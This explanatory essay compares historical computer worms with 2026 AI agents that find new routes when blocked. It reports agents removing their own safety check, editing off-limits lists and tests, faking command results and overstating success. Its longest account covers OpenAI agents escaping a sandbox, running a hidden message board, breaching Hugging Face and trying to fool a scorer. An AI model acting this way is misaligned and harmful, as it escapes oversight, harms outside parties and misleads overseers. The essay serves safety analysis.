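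People changed WannaCry faster. Within days of Hutchins's registration, researchers found two new versions. One contacted a different address, which a researcher then registered, and the other had the check disabled. Whoever made the second version seems to have altered the finished program without having the source code. This version's encryption component did not work, so it spread without locking anyone's files.

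### Conficker's authors against the defenders

Conficker is the best-documented case of people adapting a worm to its opponents. It appeared on 21 November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the security flaw it exploited, and was designed to build a botnet, a set of infected computers controlled remotely. Nobody has publicly identified its author or authors. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with fifteen of the defenders, describes what each side did.

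Botnets had often received orders through a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Machines infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried them all, so the worm's author needed to register only one in advance. The names looked random, but a formula in the code generated them. Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) recounts that researchers worked out the formula, predicted each day's names, and began registering them before the worm's author could. At first they bought the names commercially, which would cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm existed.

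The security company FireEye had already tried a similar approach in late 2008 against a botnet called Srizbi, registering domain names before the botnet's operators could. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to continue, and they regained control. The Conficker defenders got further because they formed a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies, the registries that sell domain names, and ICANN, the organization that coordinates them.

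The author responded to these efforts with new versions. The first version looked up the locations of computers in a file on an outside website. After researchers cut off access to the file, the second version, released on 29 December, carried a copy inside it. It also avoided domains connected with security researchers, switched off certain antivirus products, and could spread on USB drives. In mid-February 2009, as the coalition was blocking the daily names, another version appeared that could receive updates without contacting any domain.

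The biggest change followed within weeks. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery of the new version, Conficker D (C in most other accounts), to 4 March. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, spread over 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .cn). Many of these belonged to individual countries, so the defenders needed the cooperation of registries in over a hundred countries and had less than three weeks to get it.

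The larger number also made it harder for the author to reach infected machines. A machine with one of the early versions tried all 250 names, so a single name the author controlled could have reached every infected machine that was online. A machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so a single name would reach 1% of the machines in a day. Even if the author held one name every day for a month, and each machine picked its 500 at random, only about 26% of the machines would have made contact (1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26). The defenders had 200 times as many names to block, but each name they missed mattered much less.

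This may be why some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time. They were more worried about another new feature, which let infected computers find each other and exchange updates directly. An update that reached 1% of the machines could then spread to others without using a domain. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) took this part of the program apart in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* and found that one infected machine could pass new code straight into the copy of the worm running on another.

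Nobody has questioned the author, so we can only infer that the new versions were responses to the defenders, but the inference is strong. The replaced location file matches a specific defensive step, and the new channels appeared when the coalition was closing the old one. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) likewise describes the first two versions as the start of a chain of revisions meant to keep the worm hard to eradicate.

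The blocking also tested the program itself, because it cut some copies off from the author and missed others. Nearly a million machines still received the new version. The rest kept the early versions. A year after the first release, between five and thirteen million computers still had those versions and were calculating 250 names a day, none of which connected them to the author. None of these copies developed another way to get instructions. Conficker could work through a long list, which is grade 3 behavior, but any new kind of list had to come from the author.

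*An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) calls Conficker one of a new breed of "self-updating" worms. Conficker did fetch and install its own updates, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the worm also wrote them.

Staniford and colleagues had foreseen this kind of worm in 2002. Earlier worms had fetched instructions from web pages or chat channels, and defenders had quickly removed the pages and tracked the channels. Staniford and colleagues argued that copies of a worm would next pass commands to each other, each cryptographically signed by the worm's author so that nobody else could take control. In their simulation of a million machines, once the worm had infected 95% of them, each copy knew of four others on average just from spreading. If the worm's author discovered a new security hole, they could send out a way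 to exploit it, and a few thousand surviving copies would be enough to start another rapid outbreak. Staniford and colleagues were forecasting what people would do with better tools, and in their scenario the worm's author still has to find the hole.

The Working Group says its main success was that the worm's author never gained control of the whole botnet, and its main failure was that millions of machines stayed infected. The only significant use of the botnet anyone saw was in April 2009, when the author installed software that sent spam and frightened people into buying fake antivirus products. The blocking probably helped keep the harm that low, but the Rendon Group also reports that the author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity. The outcome is weak evidence that a coalition like this could hold back an equally capable opponent who kept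 trying.

### Programs and campaigns

The table applies the five grades to the programs alone, without the people behind them.

| Case | Obstacle | Response of the program | Response of its authors or operators | Grade of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Sites shut off mail, then blocked the compiling step | Used its other built-in routes, then failed | A friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping it | 3 |
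| Code Red, spreading, 2001 | A fixed seed led every copy to the same addresses | Kept probing the same addresses | Someone released a corrected version after a week | 1 |
| Code Red, attack, 2001 | The White House moved its site | Attacked the old address or went dormant | No known change of target | 1 |
| Slammer, 2003 | Networks filtered port 1434 | Kept sending packets to that port | None known | 1 |
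| Blaster, 2003 | Microsoft retired the target's name | Did not look for the real update site | Other people released variants | 1 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Engineers removed the new code from seven servers | Ran the old function on those servers too | Staff widened the fault before they stopped it | 1 (designed as 2) |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A researcher registered the address it checked | Quit wherever it could reach the address | Someone disabled the check within days | 1 |
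| Conficker, early versions, 2008 | Defenders registered the 250 daily names | Kept trying each day's names | Added 50,000 daily names and direct links between machines | 3 |

None of the worms in the table could adapt, but several of the campaigns could, if a campaign means a program and the people who release and revise it. Together, Conficker and its author reached grade 5. They found new routes when defenders closed old ones, and the worm avoided researchers' domains, which shows that its author was thinking about who would be looking for it.

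So the old record includes experience with adaptive opponents as well as rigid ones. The people fighting Conficker faced an adaptive opponent for months, and it beat some of their defenses. But these opponents adapted at a human pace. Conficker's second version came 38 days after the first, Code Red's corrected seed took a week, and even the WannaCry variants took a day or more. Each revision also had to reach the infected machines, either through a new outbreak or through a channel that defenders could try to close, and any copies the defenders cut off stayed the same.

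The campaigns that adapted were also attacks, whose creators wanted them to continue. In the two accidents, people tried to stop the program. Knight's engineers tried to halt their own router, though their first attempt went badly. During the Morris outbreak, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, a friend of Morris's, posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning that told administrators which services to fix or switch off. It included a detail about finger that, according to Eichin and Rochlis, only the worm's originator could have known at that hour. These accidents are closer precedents for a reckless AI agent than Conficker is, but neither shows what happens when a runaway system looks for a way around attempts to stop it, because neither program could do that and nobody was doing it for them.

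## Experiments on whether AI agents find new routes when blocked

Since 2023, researchers have been testing AI agents for an ability that Code Red and Conficker lacked, which is finding a new route when blocked. Most of these tests measure how far an agent gets when nobody interferes. Researchers rarely close the route an agent is using to see what it does next, so some of the best evidence comes from laboratory accidents and from tasks that researchers deliberately made impossible.

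### From separate skills to a working chain

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed testing language models for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this ability could acquire money and computers, make copies of itself, and adapt to problems it met. Testing for adaptation is close to the blocking test, but much of the later work focused on replication, which is easier to score.

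In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, getting the model running on new computers, and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models for the UK's AI Security Institute and found no credible threat of self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of 20 groups of tasks. However, a pass required only a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which a model can reach by succeeding just 7% of the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to get through identity checks or set up copies that would last.

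In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the full sequence, telling agents to break into a server, copy a language model onto it and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, succeeded in 33% of the runs it attempted but only 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely available Qwen model instead.

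The Qwen models copied themselves. In the longest demonstration, one of them, given a single instruction, spread through a chain of three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each machine had a different weakness, and the instruction contained nothing about the later ones, so the agent had to work out a new attack each time.

Nobody was trying to stop the agent, though. Each target had one easy weakness, no defensive software, and login details that the agent could find once it had broken in. In some runs the agent, unprompted, downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the previous machine. That was a new route, but the usual one was still open, so it is not evidence of how the agent would respond to a block.

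Several experts were unimpressed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers had told the models to replicate and directed them to vulnerable systems. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, was more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control, and noted that a full language model is much harder to copy than a small worm. The files came to about 119 gigabytes, which would be easy to notice on a monitored network. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, described the system as "more a worm with a planner attached" than a step toward consciousness.

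These are good reasons to doubt that models are about to escape on their own initiative, but they have little bearing on how a runaway agent would respond to a block. Unlike the old worms, an agent can plan, and a reckless one can use planning to get around a block even if it has no wish to reproduce.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. It compares RepliBench with another 2025 study that had conflicting results, and notes that neither showed replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The Palisade experiment adds evidence of a break-in, but not of evading detection.

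### The adaptive worm

Guan and colleagues came closer to the conditions of an outbreak. Their worm, published in June 2026, composes its attacks as it goes, using a freely available language model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). A surrounding program, called a harness, splits each attack into phases and calls the model several times at every step to propose a plan, compare it with what has already failed, act, and judge whether the attack is making progress. Copies of the worm share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

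According to Guan and colleagues, even a worm with a large library of prewritten attacks has trouble with weaknesses that differ from machine to machine, such as careless permission settings, because its author would have to write the attack without seeing the machine. Their worm identified such weaknesses in 82.6% of cases, about as often as cataloged software flaws (80.3%).

The worm ran fifteen times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, Windows computers and small devices such as printers and cameras. Each run began with one copy and lasted seven days, with no human help. In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

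The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, which does not match these averages:

23.1 / 33 = 70.0%

23.1 / 31.3 = 73.8%

The published figure is therefore the number of machines taken over divided by the number of weaknesses found. A set-up error made one machine impossible to take over in ten of the runs, but allowing for that raises the 70% to about 71%. The paper's other headline percentage, the 61.8% of the network that was copied to, does use all 33 machines as its denominator. The slip is small and doesn't change the main finding.

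Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty code rather than a bad choice of attack. The worm made up for this by trying again. It succeeded in all 15 attempts on one machine, but in only one of 54 on another. Successes like that last one may owe more to the number of attempts than to replanning, since each new copy of the worm started from scratch. The distinction between repeated attempts and replanning matters for predicting what a single agent would do with a single chance, though it makes little difference to the machine's owner.

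Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. It relied on published information that the harness looked up while running, rather than discovering the weaknesses itself. For two of the three machines, this information was a single document with instructions. Still, the worm could use a new weakness once someone had described it in a document it could read, whereas a person had to write a new program for each improvement in the Code Red series.

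### Conditions the worm did not face

No defender responded to the worm in any of the fifteen runs. Guan and colleagues describe the victim as a "passive observer." The machines kept logs but had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defense that could counter the worm, and nobody repaired a weakness to see what the worm would do next.

The network was also unusually easy to move through. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could connect to every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They expect that even basic internal barriers would have limited the spread substantially. They also chose not to give the worm any instructions or tools for hiding, so the runs don't show whether it could have stayed hidden during the roughly five days it took to reach half the network.

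The main runs also simplified how the worm gets computing power. The worm is supposed to run its model on GPUs it has captured, but in these runs all the copies used a shared bank of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the agent started with the passwords and got the model running on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

The experiment shows that one program can find many different ways into many different machines, so repairing one weakness across a network would leave other machines open to it. It doesn't show that the worm could get back into a machine after someone had repaired the only weakness there, so patching might still stop such a worm.

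### Obstacles the worm met by accident

The closest thing to a blocking test in the paper is an unplanned incident described in the appendix. For safety, each new copy of the worm checked that it was running inside the laboratory's virtual machines and quit if it was not. A bug made this check fail on two operating systems, so copies sent to machines running them quit as soon as they started. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the worm's code, removed it and launched the copy again.

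This incident passes every step of the test. The goal was a running copy, the usual route was closed, another was open, and the agent responded in a way the designers had neither listed nor wanted. In another incident, downloads kept failing because a machine lacked a security certificate, so the agent worked out the cause and switched to a type of connection that did not need one. At various points, agents also found the researchers' list of off-limits machines and deleted their intended target from it.

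None of these incidents let the worm out of the laboratory. The main barriers ran outside the virtual machines, where the agents could not edit them, and they held. Guan and colleagues conclude that researchers should never rely on code an agent controls to confine that agent. The incidents are anecdotes, and without a count of the times an agent met the same obstacle and gave up, we can't tell how often the worm would get past one.

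One more incident is a weaker test than it appears. The researchers had accidentally packed a file of administrators' passwords with the worm, and the agents found it and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy except one they had missed, which spread through the network again. They left this run out of their averages. Like the return of Code Red in August 2001, it shows that stopping a worm means stopping every copy. But the passwords still worked, so the surviving copy could repeat what had worked before.

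### Agents that replan badly

The model also showed signs of weak replanning in the same experiment. It kept retrying failed methods, so Guan and colleagues added a rule to the harness that made it drop an idea after several failures and come up with another. The rule determined when to switch, and the model chose what to try next. The model and harness were therefore adaptive as a combined system, and the model would probably have received a lower grade if tested alone.

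*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to a deliberate blocking test. Agents had to solve problems by combining functions from a set of more than four thousand, and their plans could fail for reasons outside their control. The best models often chose the right function at first but struggled to form and carry out a backup plan, even when the researchers narrowed the choice of functions.

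Those models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities they track for METR are also getting harder to measure. A failure recorded in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about an agent at the end of 2026.

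In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a more recent failure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method of training language models. The paper compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

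The two models' behavior when they got stuck is at least as informative as their scores. Both reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better-looking result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Whether the models found a new route depends on the goal, which the blocking test requires us to name first. They did if the goal was a higher score, but if it was a better training method, they hit an obstacle and failed to get around it.

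Newer models also fell short, although they had probably seen the human method in training. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several discouraging experiments, even though the route was open.

Inventing a training method is much harder than getting around most blocks, and feedback comes slowly. An agent whose connection fails usually finds out at once and can try something else within seconds. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations have found agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Finding an open connection is easy to verify, so the Epoch AI result is weak evidence that agents would fail at it. Predictions of what a security team will do next are harder to check, so agents' weakness at open-ended research might carry over to making them.

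### Tasks with no legitimate solution

Researchers can also close every legitimate route and see whether the agent stops. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that any reported success on an impossible task must come from an unintended shortcut. The question matters in practice because agents with unsolvable tasks at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

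*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing the automated tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Agents were told to put the instructions first, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. GPT-5 still passed the impossible tests in 76% of tasks in one set based on real software projects and 54% in another, but in only 2.9% of tasks in a set of simpler, single-file problems.

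The agents cheated in four main ways. Some edited the tests. Others changed what counted as "equal" so that any answer would match, counted how many times a test had run so they could answer differently each time, or wrote a special exception for the value being tested. OpenAI's models used all four methods, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

Because of this variety, blocking one method was only a partial defense. Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing them, but it left the other methods open. Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero because every method needed access to them, though the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Renaming the compiler had similarly stopped the Morris worm by removing something all its methods needed.

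Zhong and colleagues found that some agents cheated much less when they were allowed to quit by flagging a task for a human. On one set of tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded instruction and 1% under the strictest one. Letting agents keep submitting after a failure raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. An agent's response to a block therefore depends partly on its instructions, unlike a worm's.

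The exact percentages are uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and excluded 54 of the 348 tasks in one software set and 66 of 348 in the other, because the changes meant to make them impossible had broken the test files. It isn't clear whether removing those tasks would raise or lower the original rates.

Some agents that cannot finish a task pretend to have finished it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invented buttons that were not on the screen, skipped steps they could not do, or reported success too early. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents mostly make up a result when a tool fails silently, and report the failure honestly when they receive a signal that the tool failed. This fits Kenton and colleagues' condition that a system must be able to learn of a change before we can judge its response.

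A worm that wrongly records an infection has not infected anything, so it has not found a new route, but the false record can mislead an observer who relies on the agent's own account. Guan and colleagues inspected the machines directly because their worm could rewrite its own code, so they could not trust its logs.

### Grading the agents of 2026

An agent with a command line and a network connection belongs at grade 4, and the deleted safety check is the clearest example. The grade describes what an agent can do, but the same agent may repeat a failed method, give up on a good one or fake the result. A forecast therefore also requires a success rate, measured with the same harness and instructions.

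These experiments offer little evidence for grade 5, which requires the agent to have a model of the defender, because hardly any of them included a defender. The closest hint comes from two runs in which the adaptive worm, without being asked, set up its copies to restart if something shut them down. It may have expected someone to try, or it may have been copying common practice, since administrators set up ordinary software to restart after a crash. Distinguishing these explanations would require a defender who removes the restart mechanism and then watches whether the agent hides the next one.

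## What OpenAI's agents did when blocked in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally ran something closer to a full blocking test than most laboratory experiments. Its security staff closed the route that agents had been using to escape their sandbox, and the company then started tens of thousands of new agents in the repaired sandbox.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The agents had no direct connection to the internet. They could download extra software from a server inside OpenAI's network that ran a program called Artifactory. This server became their main way to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

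The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a file it could not get. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get online.

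A team at OpenAI saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a day after agents had given themselves administrator rights over the server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then sent so much traffic that the server went down on 4 July.

Over the next two days, OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the message board. It also revoked the agents' shared login, blocked the weaknesses they had used, and limited the kinds of request they could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight GMT, agents were on the internet again. They had found a different, previously unknown weakness in the package server. *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in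 lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they set up a new message board later that day. This time they left notes as folder names instead of files on the server.

This episode meets the conditions of the blocking test. The goal was to contact an outside address, which is easy to check. OpenAI had closed the known route, but another was open. A fixed program would have kept failing, as the three attempts on 6 July did. Nobody could have listed the new route in advance, because nobody knew the weakness existed.

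It is less clear where the adaptation took place. The agents that got out on 8 July were new runs, with no memory of the route OpenAI had closed. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the internet access were available, so the model may have learned then to look for exits in the package server. Such learning takes weeks and requires people to keep the training going.

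One agent's behavior on 9 July is clearer evidence of adaptation. After taking control of the virtual computer around its sandbox, it tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package server during the same run, although it may have picked up the method from the message board.

Once online, agents looked for material about their test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' login details in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Hugging Face rejected some requests as automated traffic, so agents tried to disguise where they were connecting from. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of those machines. The intrusion lasted roughly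 two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and this block held. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one of the remaining agents decided to wait, another posted on the message board that a login no longer worked, and a third attributed the errors to an overloaded server. But many agents, including the main organizers of the attack, had stopped running early on 12 July for unknown reasons, so fewer were left to look for a way back in.

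OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a stolen key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator rights there. A new alert led staff to start shutting down the tests that evening. By the end of the next day, they had stopped the test from running, closed the outgoing connections from the research sandboxes, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Staff found and shut down one leftover version of the main model on 29 July, but OpenAI reports no further break-ins. Staff had cut off every route at once, as some sites did during the Morris outbreak, and could have done so on 27 June.

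### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness does not actually allow such an attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents discussed *d* tasks in all, the share of each group that came up was:

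unsolved tasks: 0.93*d* / 198

other tasks: 0.07*d* / 700

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. That is more than the 198 tasks that no model has solved, even though some of those may be possible. One explanation is that OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks in unintended ways.

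Impossible tasks do not fully explain the break-in, since an agent can also give up. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be highly persistent, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to use the message board. Training had also rewarded some workarounds. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Probing of this kind became more frequent during one of the model's training runs.

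### How the agents worked together

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and colleagues studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board.

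An agent with an impossible task set up the main board by asking for ideas. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which then directed hundreds of others, either itself or through agents it had put in charge. Such a group is harder to stop than a single agent because ending an agent's run does not erase what it has passed on. The agents that regained administrator rights on 19 July used material that others had left behind.

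The investigation had several limits. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in May and on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made several errors that the investigators caught only later, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained command results that agents had faked, though all the faked results the investigators found were small tests. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classifications of agents' goals.

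### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not included, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. They built easier versions of the target programs, learned to fake the results of commands, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked.

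The agents had some understanding of the system that would check them, and they tried to improve that understanding. Some set up scripts to report back to the board when the scorer ran, after the agents' own runs had ended. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. None of this corrected the central mistake. The agents also discussed their deceptions openly in their written reasoning, apparently assuming that the scorer would not look there.

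The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but they gave less thought to human defenders. In the examples that Wijk and colleagues saw, they were mostly dealing with whatever blocked their next move. One agent considered keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch," which suggests that it expected someone to repair the weakness. Grade 5 requires this kind of foresight, but it was rare. As a group, the agents were clearly at grade 4 and showed some grade 5 behavior, which they did badly.

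The agents were bad at modelling defenders, and their mistake did damage. They broke into another company largely to get around a check that nobody was making. Morris's precaution against fake copies of his worm had also done damage.

### Agents that objected

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were participating.

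One agent refused to take part because it recognized that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. Others set narrower limits. One could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers but chose not to, though it kept using stolen login details. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and complied when a different agent vetoed this as social engineering.

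Wijk and colleagues also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none of them alerted anyone. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. *ImpossibleBench* found that GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag a task for a human, so a clear reporting channel might have changed some agents' choices. But these agents did not look for a channel, even when they wrote that they had none.

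Very few of these agents stopped on their own after getting past a block. They ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company later found that those safeguards greatly reduced such behavior.

### Recklessness or power-seeking

The agents' stated motives mostly fit recklessness. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as hoping to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Elastic Security Labs reports, based on Hugging Face's timeline, that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets, which is consistent with these motives.

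In both reports the agents were trying to pass a test, but the reports differ on what the agents were mainly looking for. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal answers, while Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to fool the scorer mattered more. The second account is more convincing, because the agents could already calculate the flags.

Some of the evidence suggests power-seeking. Of the same 100 agents, 66 had a broader interest in login details or shared infrastructure, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Some agents aimed to build general capabilities that might help their peers. Yet many gave little priority to their own survival. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments that could crash them or make them fail their tasks, and one went ahead after another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath."

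An agent seeking lasting power for itself would be unlikely to sacrifice itself, but a group could still gain power through members that do. Work for a group also has no obvious end. A reckless agent working alone should stop once it has passed its test, but some of these agents kept helping the others after deciding that they had ruined their own chances.

The mouse experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe suggests a way to find out what the agents were trying to achieve. A researcher could tell them that they had all passed and see whether they kept collecting login details. The investigators could not have tried this on the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. For now, "reckless" describes the individual agents well, but whether it describes the group is less certain.

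### Comparison with the Morris worm

Rob Joyce's comparison with the Morris worm was mainly about the aftermath. In Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026), he says the incident will change how people think about their infrastructure, as the worm did. The agents behaved differently from the worm in most respects, and his comparison does not imply otherwise.

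| Point of comparison | Morris worm, 1988 | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided to enter other people's machines | Morris | The agents |
| Where the routes came from | Morris wrote them all in advance | Agents found them while running |
| Response when people closed a route | Used its other built-in routes | Found a new route within two days |
| Cooperation | Copies checked for one another so that extra ones would quit | About 1,200 agents shared tools, login details and assignments |
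| Model of the opponent | Morris's guesses, which the worm could not revise | The agents' own guesses, which they tested but did not correct |
| Reach | About 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet | Dozens of machines at Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI's network and a few outside accounts |
| What stopped it | Cutting connections and blocking a step that every route needed | Cutting connections and shutting down the agents |

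The 1988 worm spread much further than OpenAI's agents with much less ability, because it copied itself and the early internet was poorly protected. The agents did not need to copy themselves, since OpenAI had started them all. OpenAI could therefore end every run from one place, which nobody could do with the worm.

Both episodes began with someone testing security. According to Harvard Law School, Morris told prosecutors that he meant to probe the internet's weaknesses, though the more familiar account is that he wanted to measure its size. But he chose to send a program into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents.

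That difference may matter in court. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) regards the 1991 appeal ruling against Morris as a guide to liability for AI agents, because the court upheld his conviction even though the worm had spread without further direction from him. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case over the July incident would succeed, because the company or individual would have to have been at least reckless (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

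Joyce also thinks organizations should install patches on internet-facing devices at once, without testing them first, because AI lets attackers exploit newly announced weaknesses so quickly. Faster patching would have helped with only part of what OpenAI's agents did. On 19 July they used a weakness that had recently become public. But they first got out of the repaired sandbox through one that had no patch yet, and they got into Hugging Face partly with login details that people had left exposed.

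### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes in Fortune that AI developers had long expected something like it and still do not know how to prevent it. These views are compatible, since a particular combination can be rare even if many others would also lead to an escape. Three models showed the behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model took part in the incident, and the agents of 19 July ran on a third model.

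Nextgov reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found similar behavior in agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents took unauthorized actions on the public internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. OpenAI's agents had ruled out a much milder approach to a stranger, but that restraint does not seem to be shared by all agents.

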